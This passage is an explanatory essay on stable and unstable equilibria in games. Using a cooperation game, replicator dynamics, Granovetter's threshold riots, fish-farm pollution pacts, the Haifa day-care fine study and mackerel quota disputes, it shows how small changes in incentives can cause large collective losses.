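# Stable and unstable equilibria in competitive systems, and how small changes in incentives cause large losses

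## Stable and unstable equilibria, and two ways a small shift can matter

Game theory studies situations in which each person's outcome depends on what others do as well. Its best-known concept, the Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. An equilibrium can be good or bad for the people in it, and it can be stable or unstable. A fishing fleet may keep to its quotas for a decade, and savers may leave their money in a bank for even longer, but whether either arrangement survives a disruption depends on what the rest want to do once a few people have overfished or withdrawn their money. The Nash condition does not cover that case, because it considers only one person changing their choice while everyone else keeps theirs.

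CORE Econ's *Tipping points, instability, and lock-in*, part of an economics textbook, introduces the subject with Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. Driving on the left was an equilibrium as long as everyone did it, and driving on the right became one as soon as everyone had switched. Game theorists call this a coordination game, meaning that it has several equilibria and the best choice depends on what enough others choose. Each side of the road is also a stable equilibrium, meaning that the system returns to it after a small disturbance, because a driver who strays across risks a collision and has good reason to move back. From an unstable equilibrium, a small disturbance grows. For example, a ball resting on top of a hill rolls away after a nudge, whereas one resting at the bottom of a pit rolls back.

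### One game with one variable payoff

A simple game illustrates most of the vocabulary. Members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects (seeks a private gain at the other's expense). Two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns nothing and the defector earns T, the temptation to defect.

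| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | 4 | 0 |
| A defector earns | T | 1 |

Let x be the share of cooperators in the population. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and so earns 4x on average. A defector earns T with probability x and 1 the rest of the time, which comes to Tx + (1 − x). Cooperation therefore pays better when

4x > Tx + 1 − x, or (5 − T)x > 1, or x > 1/(5 − T).

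At T = 3 the required share is one half. If people gradually switch to whichever strategy earns more, a population with more than 50% cooperators moves to 100% and everyone earns 4, while a population with fewer moves to zero and everyone earns 1. The 50% mark is the tipping point, an unstable equilibrium between two stable ones. The starting states above it form the basin of attraction of full cooperation, and those below it form the basin of full defection.

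If T rises to 3.4, the tipping point moves to 1/1.6, or 62.5%. In a population where 60% cooperate, a cooperator earned 2.40 and a defector 2.20 before the change, so cooperation was spreading. After it, the cooperator still earns 2.40 but the defector earns 2.44, so defection spreads instead. The gap then widens, because each further defection lowers cooperators' earnings more than defectors'. The population ends with no cooperators and everyone earning 1, when it had been on its way to everyone earning 4. Raising T by 0.4 therefore reduces everyone's eventual income by three quarters, even though nobody earns T in either end state, since a defector earns it only from a cooperator.

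At T = 4 the tipping point reaches 100%. Full cooperation is still a Nash equilibrium, since a lone defector earns 4, the same as everyone else, but its basin has shrunk to that one state. Once there are two defectors, they sometimes meet each other and earn 1 where a cooperator would have earned 0, so they earn more on average than cooperators do. Above 4 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the others do, even though everyone would earn more if all cooperated than if all defected. So T = 4 is a critical value, the value of a payoff, price or other condition at which an equilibrium appears, disappears or changes stability. It differs from a tipping point, which is a state of the population, here a share of cooperators.

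A list of the game's equilibria gives little warning of any of this. At T = 3.99 the list still includes one in which everyone earns 4, and at T = 4.01 only the one that pays 1 remains. Zhang (2024), in *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games*, measures a game's efficiency by comparing the total payoff in its Nash equilibria with what the players could achieve if they were not limited to equilibria, and finds that this measure is typically unstable when the game changes slightly. Zhang sees this as potentially good news, since a small change to the rules may also greatly improve the outcome. In the T game, though, most of the damage comes well before the good equilibrium disappears. At T = 3.99 cooperation survives only if more than 99% of the population cooperates, so a population that had slipped to 98% would already be falling to the equilibrium that pays 1, even though the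 good equilibrium still exists.

### The replicator equation

"People drift towards whatever earns more" is an assumption about behaviour, and the standard way to make it exact is replicator dynamics, an adjustment rule in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. Biologists use it for natural selection, where earning more means leaving more offspring, and economists can read it as imitation of the successful. It dates from the 1970s, and Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, describe it as still the most widely used equation in evolutionary game theory. Write C for what a cooperator earns, D for what a defector earns and A for the population average. The share of cooperators then changes at the rate

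dx/dt = x(C − A).

Since A = xC + (1 − x)D, the bracket equals (1 − x)(C − D), and putting in the payoffs of the T game gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(5 − T)x − 1].

When the right-hand side is zero, the state is a rest point, meaning the share does not change by itself under the given adjustment rule. The T game has rest points at x = 0, at x = 1 and, when T is below 4, at the tipping point 1/(5 − T).

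The slope of the right-hand side at a rest point determines whether the point is stable. If the slope is negative, a small increase in the share makes dx/dt negative and a small decrease makes it positive, so the share returns to the rest point. If the slope is positive, a small change in either direction grows. Small deviations grow or shrink roughly as e raised to the slope times the elapsed time, so the slope also determines how fast the share moves away or returns. The slope is −1 at x = 0 for every T, T − 4 at full cooperation, and (4 − T)/(5 − T) at the tipping point.

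| T | Tipping point | Slope at full cooperation | Slope at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | −2 | +0.67 |
| 3 | 50% | −1 | +0.50 |
| 3.4 | 62.5% | −0.6 | +0.38 |
| 3.9 | 90.9% | −0.1 | +0.09 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

In a fully cooperative population, everyone earns 4 at both T = 3 and T = 3.9, so an observer would see no difference between the two. But the third column shows that a handful of defectors takes ten times as long to die out at T = 3.9.

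The survey *Evolutionary games on graphs* collects the standard theorems relating Nash equilibria to rest points of the replicator equation. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, and every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. A strict equilibrium, in which a lone deviator loses by deviating, always attracts the states around it. An unstable rest point need not be a Nash equilibrium. At T = 5, for example, a population made up entirely of cooperators is a rest point because it contains no defectors who could multiply, but it is not a Nash equilibrium because a single defector would earn 5 while the others earn 4.

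### Shocks and payoff changes

Two kinds of small shift can make cooperation collapse in a population with 60% cooperators at T = 3. A shock, such as a scandal or an influx of newcomers, can reduce the share of cooperators to 49%. That is below the tipping point, so the share then falls to zero even though no payoff has changed. A change in payoffs can instead raise the tipping point above the current share of cooperators before anyone changes their behavior, as the rise to T = 3.4 did, or remove it, as any T above 4 does. A population can withstand one kind of shift and still be vulnerable to the other. At T = 3, full cooperation can recover from a shock that turns nearly half the members into defectors, but it would not survive a new opportunity that raised T to 4.1.

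Research on climate and ecosystems makes the same division. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) separates tipping caused by noise, which pushes a system out of its usual state, from tipping at a bifurcation, the mathematical term for what happens at a critical value. It adds a third mechanism, in which conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) defines this as the system lagging so far behind a moving stable state that it leaves the basin. This cannot happen in the T game, because its stable states stay at 0% and 100% whatever T is.

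Timing still matters in the T game. Suppose T rises from 3 to 3.4 while 60% of the population cooperates, and is later restored to 3. Under the replicator equation, the share of cooperators falls slowly at first, because defectors earn only 0.04 more than cooperators, and takes about 4.1 units of time to reach 50%. (In one unit, a few cooperators in a population of defectors shrink to 37% of their original number.) If T is restored before the share reaches 50%, cooperation recovers completely. After that, restoring T doesn't stop the decline, because the population is now in the other basin. This failure to return when the original change is undone is called hysteresis.

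The hysteresis in this game is total. No value of T brings cooperation back, because a lone cooperator among defectors earns 0 while they earn 1, whatever T is. Some other payoff has to change. Suppose the authorities charge every defector 1.1 per encounter. A defector among defectors now earns −0.1, the few remaining cooperators earn more than that, and their share starts to grow. If T = 3, the authorities can abolish the charge once that share passes one half, and it will keep growing until everyone cooperates. Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, found this effect in a model of imperfectly rational players. In that model, a government that gradually imposes taxes and then gradually removes them can leave all the players in a better equilibrium than the one they started from. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) gives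 conditions under which temporary changes to a two-player coordination game move it permanently to its best equilibrium.

Hysteresis also varies in degree. *Cooperation in changing environments* (2013) reports simulations of a prisoner's dilemma on networks, where players meet only their neighbours and cooperation can survive a temptation to defect that would destroy it in a well-mixed population. When the researchers varied the temptation slowly, starting each run from where the last had settled, the level of cooperation depended on the path taken. On random networks, whether this hysteresis appeared depended heavily on how far they moved the temptation.

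### Granovetter's riot

Everyone in the T game has the same payoffs, so everyone has the same tipping point. In real crowds, both vary from person to person. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this variation. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives what is probably the best-known example of a small change with a large effect. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does, the point at which the benefits of joining in start to outweigh the drawbacks for them.

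In Granovetter's example, 100 people stand in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. A chain like this, in which each player's change of behaviour makes the next player's change worthwhile, is called a cascade. If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the riot ends with one rioter because nobody else has a low enough threshold to follow. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

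The arithmetic resembles that of the T game. If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at one moment and F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or less, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. In the original crowd, k rioters are always enough to satisfy k + 1 people, so the number rises by one each round. In the altered crowd one rioter satisfies one person, namely himself. Since thresholds summarise costs and benefits, swapping one of them is a change in payoffs, and it has created an equilibrium that did not exist before. That equilibrium is itself vulnerable to a shock. If one bystander throws a stone by accident, there are two rioters, both people with threshold 2 join in, and the rest of the crowd follows.

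Real crowds are unlikely to have such evenly spaced thresholds, so Granovetter repeated the exercise with thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. The riot grows to only about six people as the standard deviation rises to roughly 12.2, then jumps to nearly 100 just past that value. The average stays at 25, so the change in spread alone causes the jump. At the critical value, the stable state with few rioters merges with the tipping point above it and both disappear, much as the tipping point of the T game merges with full cooperation at T = 4. Random variation can also change the outcome. When Granovetter drew crowds of 100 at random from a large city whose thresholds follow the even 0-to-99 pattern, about half had one rioter or none.

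In Granovetter's model, people always act once their threshold is reached and never before. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each simulated person a small probability of acting too early or failing to act, about 3% on average, and allowed rioters to go home again. They ran the model at the critical spread of 12.2. With exact thresholds, the riot spread to nearly everyone in a quarter of the crowds and stalled in the others. With the small errors, it spread to nearly everyone within about 25 rounds. The random errors made the outcome more predictable because they kept supplying the missing instigators. They helped much less in groups of ten, which stayed hard to predict. The extreme sensitivity in the 1978 example therefore comes partly from its exact thresholds, and it is a greater concern for small groups than for large crowds.

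### What stability assumes about behaviour

Macy and Evtushenko changed only how people respond to their situation, and the outcome changed. Stability, in the sense used so far, is always defined relative to a rule for how people adjust. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) surveys a family of these rules, including best-response dynamics, in which people move to whichever option is currently best, and fictitious play, in which they respond to the others' past choices. The choice of rule hardly matters for the T game, because any rule that moves the population gradually towards the better-earning option puts the tipping point in the same place.

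A small shift can matter a great deal once people can overshoot. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) studies congestion games, in which players choose among resources, such as roads, that get worse as more people use them. In one case, a very large number of drivers choose between two identical roads. The only equilibrium is an even split, which is also the best outcome for the drivers as a whole. Each day some drivers shift to the road that was faster the day before, and *a* measures how strongly they react. When the delay on a road is proportional to its traffic, the even split is stable if *a* is below 4 and unstable if it is above 4.

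Suppose 60% of drivers start on the northern road. With a = 2, the share falls to 50.1% the next day, almost an even split. With a = 5, it falls to 36%, rises to 70% the day after, and keeps swinging more widely until the road carries about 86% of the traffic one day and 14% the next. The average delay is then about 50% higher than under the even split. The roads and the equilibrium are the same in both cases, and only the strength of the drivers' reactions differs. The possible losses are larger when delay rises more steeply with traffic. If delay grows as the p-th power of traffic, the critical value of a is 2^(p+1)/p, and as drivers become more reactive, the average delay approaches 2^p times the lowest possible.

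The economist Igal Milchtaich, in *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games* (2023), defines static stability without such a rule, using only the players' incentives. His definition has the players move one at a time from one outcome to another, sums what each gains or loses by their own move, and averages the total over the possible orders of moving. If the average is negative for every other outcome they could move to, the starting outcome is globally stable. In the two-player T game, going from mutual cooperation to mutual defection changes the first mover's payoff by T − 4 and the second mover's by +1, a total of T − 3. Cooperation is therefore globally stable when T is below 3 and defection when T is above 3. Milchtaich shows that in symmetric games of this size the criterion coincides with an older one, risk dominance, which favours the choice that does better against an opponent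 equally likely to make either choice.

Static stability captures something that the slopes leave out. At T = 3.4 both ends of the T game have negative slopes and both withstand small disturbances. Yet the first player to leave mutual cooperation loses only 0.6, and the second then gains 1 by following. A local version of the test, which considers only nearby alternatives, gives the same result as the replicator equation, that cooperation is stable up to T = 4. The method adds one person's loss to another's gain, which treats the two as comparable, as *Static Stability in Games Part II* (Milchtaich, 2017) acknowledges. Many economists dislike this assumption, though it seems tolerable when payoffs are in money. Static stability also does not determine what a given population will do, because under some adjustment rules neither static nor dynamic stability implies the other.

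### Bad equilibria that do not hold

In the T game, the good outcome becomes fragile, while the bad one is stable at every T. This depends on the payoffs. Piliouras and colleagues use a standard textbook example in which the reverse is true.

The game has three players and six resources, u1, u2, u3, v1, v2 and v3. The cost to each player of using a resource equals the number of players using it. Each player can take a short route through two resources or a long one through three. Player 1's short route is u1 and v1, and her long route is u2, v2 and v3. The other players' routes follow the same pattern, with the indices shifted cyclically. If all three take their short routes, no two players share a resource and each has a cost of 2. If all three take their long routes, each u has one user and each v has two, so each player has a cost of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. This is still a Nash equilibrium, because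 a player who switches alone to her short route shares its u with one other player and its v with two, so her cost remains 2 + 3 = 5.

Economists use such cases to calculate the price of anarchy, the ratio between the cost of a game's worst equilibrium and the lowest cost the players could achieve together. Here it is 5/2, the highest possible for games whose costs rise in a straight line from a non-negative starting level. Piliouras and colleagues show that play starting near the equilibrium behind this figure moves away from it. If the other two players take their short routes with probabilities q and s, the first player saves 2q + 2s by taking hers, so she is indifferent when both probabilities are zero and wants to switch when either is higher. If each probability is one per cent, switching saves her 0.04. Her switch then gives the other two more reason to switch, and all three move towards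 a cost of 2 each. This is the reverse of the T game at T = 4, since a lone deviator breaks even but gains as soon as anyone else might deviate too.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to other bad equilibria, because the example depends on exact indifference. The textbook costs were chosen to reach the worst possible ratio, and that choice removed the bad state's basin. Piliouras and colleagues reply that changing the costs slightly, enough to make the bad state strictly stable, gives it only a negligible basin, so ordinary play would still almost never end there. That holds for games close to the textbook one. But in the T game, a lone cooperator under full defection loses the whole 1 he was earning, and at T = 3 the basin of full defection includes every population in which fewer than half the members cooperate.

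## A thousand fish farms and an agreement to filter their waste

Cooperation in the T game was an equilibrium, at least while the temptation to defect stayed below 4. Many agreements are not equilibria at all. *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a lake shared by a thousand fish farms, each with its own owner and each earning 1,000 dollars a month. The waste from each farm fouls the water and costs every farm, itself included, 1 dollar a month, so if all thousand pollute, none makes a profit. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs 300 dollars a month to run. If every farm runs one, every farm earns 700.

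Then an owner named Steve gets tired of paying for his filter and switches it off. He earns $999 and everyone else earns $699. The table shows the same comparison for a farm whose neighbours have begun switching off their filters.

| Other farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 999 |
| 300 | 400 | 699 |
| 700 | 0 | 299 |
| 999 | −299 | 0 |

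A farm that stops filtering gains 299 dollars no matter what the others do, because it saves the 300 dollars the filter costs and loses 1 dollar to its own waste. Each time a farm quits, the thousand farms together lose 700 dollars, because each loses 1 dollar to the added waste and only the quitter saves 300. Once 300 farms have quit, the next to quit earns less than the 700 dollars it earned when everyone filtered, but still 299 dollars more than if it kept filtering.

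This is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players, and in its only Nash equilibrium no farm filters and every farm earns nothing. Full filtering is an unstable rest point under replicator dynamics, like full cooperation in the T game when T is above 4, so one farm that stops filtering, such as Steve's, is enough to end it. The decline starts slowly, though. Under the replicator equation, going from one unfiltered farm to 100 takes about two thirds as long as going from one to 500, so an agreement that will fail can look healthy for a long time.

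The farm owners in Alexander's example see the problem and sign a pact that requires everyone to use a filter. One of them, Mike, ignores it and earns 999 dollars, and the others start unplugging their filters. The pact does not change any of the payoffs in the table. As Alexander notes, an owner has some reason to sign a pact that binds everyone, but often a stronger reason to stay out while everyone else signs.

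### What the fine has to be

Suppose the pact imposes a monthly fine for running without a filter, and an outsider always collects it. If the fine is 298 dollars, a farm still gains 1 dollar by switching its filter off. Every farm does so, earns nothing from its fish, and pays the fine. If the fine is 300 dollars, a farm loses 1 dollar by switching off, so every farm filters and earns 700 dollars. Raising the fine by 2 dollars, past the critical value of 299, therefore improves each farm's monthly result by 998 dollars.

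The loss is large but easy to reverse. A farm's gain from switching off its filter does not depend on what the other farms do, so there is no tipping point or hysteresis. If the fine goes back up to 300, every farm starts filtering again.

Few agreements have such a collector. More often the members watch each other, and members who have quit themselves are unlikely to report anybody. Suppose, then, that the chance of having to pay equals the share of farms still filtering. A farm that switches off faces an expected fine of F times that share, where F is the maximum fine, and switching off doesn't pay as long as

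F × (share still filtering) > 299.

| Maximum fine F (dollars) | Share that must keep filtering | Defectors the agreement survives |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 49.8% | about 500 |
| 400 | 74.8% | 252 |
| 310 | 96.5% | 35 |
| 300 | 99.7% | 3 |
| 298 | no share is enough | 0 |

Suppose a power cut stops 40 filters at once. In the lake where F is 600, the expected fine is 576 dollars, and the 40 owners switch their filters back on as soon as they can. In the lake where F is 310, the expected fine is 297.60 dollars, so each of them is 1.40 dollars better off leaving the filter off. Every further farm that quits lowers the expected fine by another 31 cents. Once 100 have quit, the expected fine is 279 dollars and the next owner saves 20 dollars a month by quitting too, so the decline has become a cascade like the one in Granovetter's crowd. Before the power cut, the two lakes' accounts looked the same,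 because every farm in both filtered its waste, earned 700 dollars and paid no fine.

Raising F back to 600 afterwards has no effect, because nobody is left to enforce it. If only one farm still filters, the chance of paying is one in a thousand, and F would have to exceed 299,000 dollars to deter anyone. The owners would need an outside collector, or about half of them would have to restart their filters together.

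Professional inspectors can produce the same fragility if their number is fixed. If they can process 50 cases a month at 3,000 dollars each, they can impose at most 150,000 dollars in fines. Divided among 500 violators, that is an average of 300 dollars each, which is just enough to deter them, but among 510 it is too little. Halving the number of inspectors halves the number of violators they can deter. If every farm is complying when the cut is made, it seems to save money without weakening the agreement.

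### Herders and irrigators

The ecologist Garrett Hardin's essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) made this kind of problem famous. In his example, a herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps everything it sells for and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin saw two solutions, private ownership and coercion that the users agree to impose on one another. Both would work on the lake. A single owner of all thousand farms would lose 700 dollars by switching off any filter, so would leave them all on. Alternatively, the farmers could agree to a reliable fine of 300 dollars for switching off a filter.

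The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought this left out what many communities had done. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) examines pastures, irrigation systems and fisheries whose users wrote and enforced their own rules, in some cases for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Ostrom also studied failures, among them Turkish fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir. The lasting arrangements tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, monitors who were users themselves or answered to them, and penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences.

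Ostrom described people who follow the rules as long as they see most others doing the same, much like the farmers on the lake with a variable fine. Her cases also suggest a way to strengthen the agreement. In Törbel, the official who caught violators kept half of each fine. When the enforcer earns money from each violator caught, enforcement need not weaken as violations increase, and the expected fine can stay near its maximum.

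### A fine that made parents later

The villages in Ostrom's book could start with small penalties and still keep order. But a small penalty can also do harm, as *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) showed at ten private day-care centres in Haifa. The centres closed at 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children, and the contract specified no consequence.

The study ran for 20 weeks in the first half of 1998. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four centres served as controls. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation, and the counting continued for four more weeks. Ten shekels was about 2.70 dollars at the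 time. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came after half past four, so the fine was roughly what a babysitter would have charged for the longest usual delay.

| Late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

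Lateness rose in all six centres, from about one pickup in twenty to one in nine, and it stayed high after the fine was removed. The fine seems to have worked at first. The six centres together had 47 late pickups in the last week before the fine and 39 in the first week with it, fewer than in any earlier week. The next four weeks had 68, 85, 103 and 121. One low week could be chance, but the steady climb afterwards suggests that parents were learning something from the centre or from each other.

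One explanation Gneezy and Rustichini offer is that parents learned from the fine how severe the owner could be. Before the fine, parents who came late too often risked an unspecified and possibly severe response, such as having their child expelled. In the paper's model, an owner is equally likely to be severe, and able to expel children, or mild, and able only to fine parents. Parents keep lateness just low enough that neither type finds it worth reacting. A fine reveals that the owner is mild, so parents come as late as they like after that. Removing the fine doesn't make the owner seem more severe.

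Another explanation is that there were two equilibria all along. A teacher who is already waiting for one child loses almost nothing by waiting for a second, so a parent may feel free to be late when others are late, and reluctant to be late when everyone else is on time. The fine may have moved the centres from the punctual equilibrium to the late one, where they remained. The fine would then be a temporary change with a permanent effect, like the temporary taxes in the T game, except that it made the outcome worse.

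The paper takes its title from an explanation based on social norms, in which parents had treated the teacher's patience as a favour to use sparingly but came to see it as a service with a price. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, the researchers had to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They acknowledge that using three norms to explain three facts is inelegant, and they could not rule out either this account or the informational one. In a related experiment, they paid people a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those who received an extra 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than those offered only the flat fee.

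The Haifa centres were few and in one part of the city, and four weeks is a short time to judge whether the effect was permanent. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) tried to replicate the result with online surveys that described a day-care centre and asked people how late they would expect to be. The fine reduced expected lateness, and the surveys showed no sign of the shift in moral attitudes that the original study had proposed. This weakens the explanation based on norms more than the Haifa result, because a survey records a first reaction, and parents in Haifa may also have come on time at first.

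The same thing could happen on the lake. Suppose each owner would feel 350 dollars' worth of shame for fouling the neighbours' water, so all of them filter without a fine. The lake's board then introduces a fine of 200 dollars, and the owners start to regard pollution as something they pay for. The deterrent falls from 350 dollars to 200, which is less than the 299 dollars an owner gains by switching off the filter, so every owner switches it off. A fine that replaces another motive has to be large enough to deter people on its own. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

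### Full compliance with the wrong rule

Even when a fine makes everyone obey a rule, it protects a resource only as far as the rule does. *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* (Chen and Szolnoki, 2018) models a thousand people who draw on a renewable resource. Each person's allowance is proportional to the remaining stock. Violators take 50% more than their allowance, and inspectors catch and fine some of them. The share of law-abiding users follows the replicator equation.

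In one example, the thousand allowances add up to 50% of the stock per unit of time, but the stock can regrow by at most 30%. Inspectors catch half of the violators, which is enough to make everyone comply eventually, but the resource still runs out. Better policing cannot prevent this, because the resource runs out even when everyone follows the rule. With a maximum growth rate of 60%, full compliance keeps the stock at a sixth of its natural level. By the same equations, the slow-growing resource would settle at half its natural level if the combined allowance were 15% of the stock per unit of time.

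Weak enforcement also does less damage in this model than on the lake. With the faster-growing resource, if inspectors catch 5% of violators instead of 50%, compliance falls to 84% and the stock settles at 10% of its natural level instead of 17%. The stock declines smoothly, without collapsing, as enforcement weakens past its critical value. The extra catch that tempts a violator is a fixed proportion of the allowance, so it shrinks with the stock, and eventually the lower expected fine offsets it again. On the lake, dropping a filter saves 299 dollars however polluted the water gets. The loss from weaker enforcement therefore depends a good deal on whether the temptation to violate shrinks as the damage grows.

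### How much of the world resembles the lake

Alexander uses the lake as one of fourteen examples of what he calls multipolar traps, along with arms races, cancer, sweatshops and overpopulated islands. In each, competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they all value. Those who refuse fall behind, and in the end everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead. He personifies the process as Moloch, a name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He lists four things that hold it back: spare resources, physical limits, the fact that many competitions reward things people want, and coordination. He expects technology to erode the first three, so he places his long-term hopes in coordination.

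Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on another blog, accepts that bad incentives are real but argues that people escape them all the time, through norms, friendship, law and repeated dealings. It suggests assuming that people are 95% selfish rather than 100%. On the lake, a farm that drops its filter gains 299 dollars and costs the other farms 999 in total. An owner who counts 5% of other people's losses as his own would feel 50 dollars of that, which would reduce the fine needed from 299 dollars to 249. He would have to count about 30% to keep his filter without a fine.

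Nintil also suggests that people could escape a bad equilibrium by talking to each other. Alexander had described a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses. Nintil answers that a family would agree over dinner to stop, then tell friends, and the rule would dissolve. That works because a family can stop in private and benefit immediately. But if ten farms agreed to filter, each would pay 300 dollars a month to avoid 10 dollars of pollution. The smallest group that benefits has 301 members, each of whom earns 1 dollar a month instead of nothing, while the 699 farms outside the group earn 301 each. The group would have to form all at once, and each member would earn more by leaving it.

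A stronger argument is that the owners deal with each other repeatedly. If they all vowed to stop filtering for good as soon as anyone did, a defector would gain 299 dollars this month and lose 700 every month after that. Any owner who values a dollar next month at more than 30 cents today would keep filtering. Full filtering would then be a Nash equilibrium without any fine, but a single broken filter would end it. If the owners instead vowed to ignore the first 35 defectors, the agreement would survive a few accidents, but 35 owners could each gain 299 dollars a month by not filtering.

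*Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through Alexander's fourteen cases and finds that reality is milder in nearly all of them. Most communities get most people to pitch in, and sellers do not keep poisoning the coffee. Mowshowitz argues that luck can't explain such a consistent pattern, so something must be holding these arrangements together. That inference is sound where an arrangement has survived many shocks, but the two lakes with fines of 600 and 310 dollars are a reason for caution where it has only gone a decade without one.

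In its sequel, *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz argues that competition destroys everything of value only when it is perfect, with many identical sellers, free entry and exit, full information and no trade barriers. Actual markets nearly always fall short of that, which leaves producers with some surplus to spend on other things. He adds that people who expect perfect competition may create it by acting as if it already existed. This is a good answer to Alexander's example of the sweatshop owner who has to cut wages or go bankrupt. But the fish farmers' problem doesn't depend on competing for customers, since Steve would gain his 299 dollars even if he were the only one selling fish in his town.

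Jonah Wilberg argues in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* that both sides have mistaken the subject. He reads the essay as describing an evolutionary process, a prisoner's dilemma under the replicator equation, in which cooperation falls to zero unless everyone cooperates at the start. He considers the rats, the sweatshops and the cancer cells the core cases because the losers in them disappear. He also replies to critics such as Nintil that widespread cooperation proves little unless they can show that it doesn't depend on a temporary abundance of resources. Nintil's objection to comparing markets with evolution may answer this. People, unlike evolution, can see a problem coming, so Steve's neighbours could introduce a fine before he switches off his filter.

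Wilberg explored the model further in two sequels. The December 2025 essay concludes that no local remedy can defeat the process within the model, because the model covers a whole population and all its dealings. Wilberg instead looks for hope in situations where cooperators outcompete defectors. The February 2026 essay adds features missing from the simple model, such as repeated meetings, networks of neighbours and the freedom to choose partners. Each can make cooperation stable past some critical value. Repeated meetings must be likely enough, and cooperators must meet each other sufficiently more often than they would by chance.

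For the lake, both conditions give the same critical value of 299/999, or about 30%. For sympathy alone to make an owner filter, he would also have to care about his neighbours' losses about 30% as much as his own. The three values match because the owner always weighs the 299 dollars he gains by not filtering against the 999 that farms can cost one another, so about 30% of that harm has to matter to him. It can matter because he cares about his neighbours, because it affects his future income, or because others tend to behave as he does.

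Choosing partners helps only if the benefits of cooperation stay among the partners. A reader of the February essay raised this objection about worldwide dangers. It also applies to the lake, where clean water reaches every farm, whether or not that farm filters its waste. Wilberg accepted the objection but thought the structure of a network would still matter somewhat. When everyone shares a resource, cooperation depends mostly on rules and penalties.

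*Studies On Slack* (2020), Alexander's later account of where such rules come from, compares foxes, which breed until they run out of rabbits and starve, with the cells of a body, which mostly refrain from multiplying at the body's expense. Unlike foxes, cells share a set of rules and an immune system that kills those that break them, and bodies with better rules have more descendants. Companies and countries can likewise fire or jail people who break their rules, and the ones with bad rules tend to lose out to others. *Moloch and multi-level selection*, a short reply to Alexander's first essay, adds that a group can also have too little internal competition. In its example, a peaceable Athens prevails over a quarrelsome Sparta but, after a thousand years without internal competition, falls to the fiercer Macedonians.

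By this argument, the fish farms are more likely to end up filtering their waste if there are many lakes. Owners on a lake with a working fine earn 700 dollars a month while those on lakes without one earn nothing, so the fine spreads as bankrupt owners sell their farms or copy the rules of neighbouring lakes. A single lake has no such competition to improve its rules, so its owners have to get the fine right themselves.

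## The North-East Atlantic mackerel quotas since 2000

Much like the owners on a single lake, the states that fish for mackerel in the North-East Atlantic share one stock, and no higher authority can fine them. The mackerel spawn mainly west of Ireland, feed farther north in summer, and pass through several countries' waters on the way. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, each coastal state controls fishing within 200 nautical miles of its shore, so it can limit its own catch but not the next country's.

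From 1999 the European Union, Norway and the Faroe Islands agreed each year on a total catch and divided it among themselves, setting part aside for international waters, where Russia did most of the fishing. They had refused to recognise Iceland as a coastal state for mackerel (Toumasatos and Steinshamn, *Coalition formation with externalities*, 2017), but this hardly mattered while Iceland had almost no mackerel.

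### The fish move north

In 2007 large quantities of mackerel appeared off Iceland. The economist Rögnvaldur Hannesson reviews the possible causes in *Implicit Cooperation?* (2013). The stock had grown, the plankton it eats had become scarcer, and the sea around Iceland was warmer, though the warming had begun about ten years earlier. Marine biologists had reached no firm conclusion about the cause.

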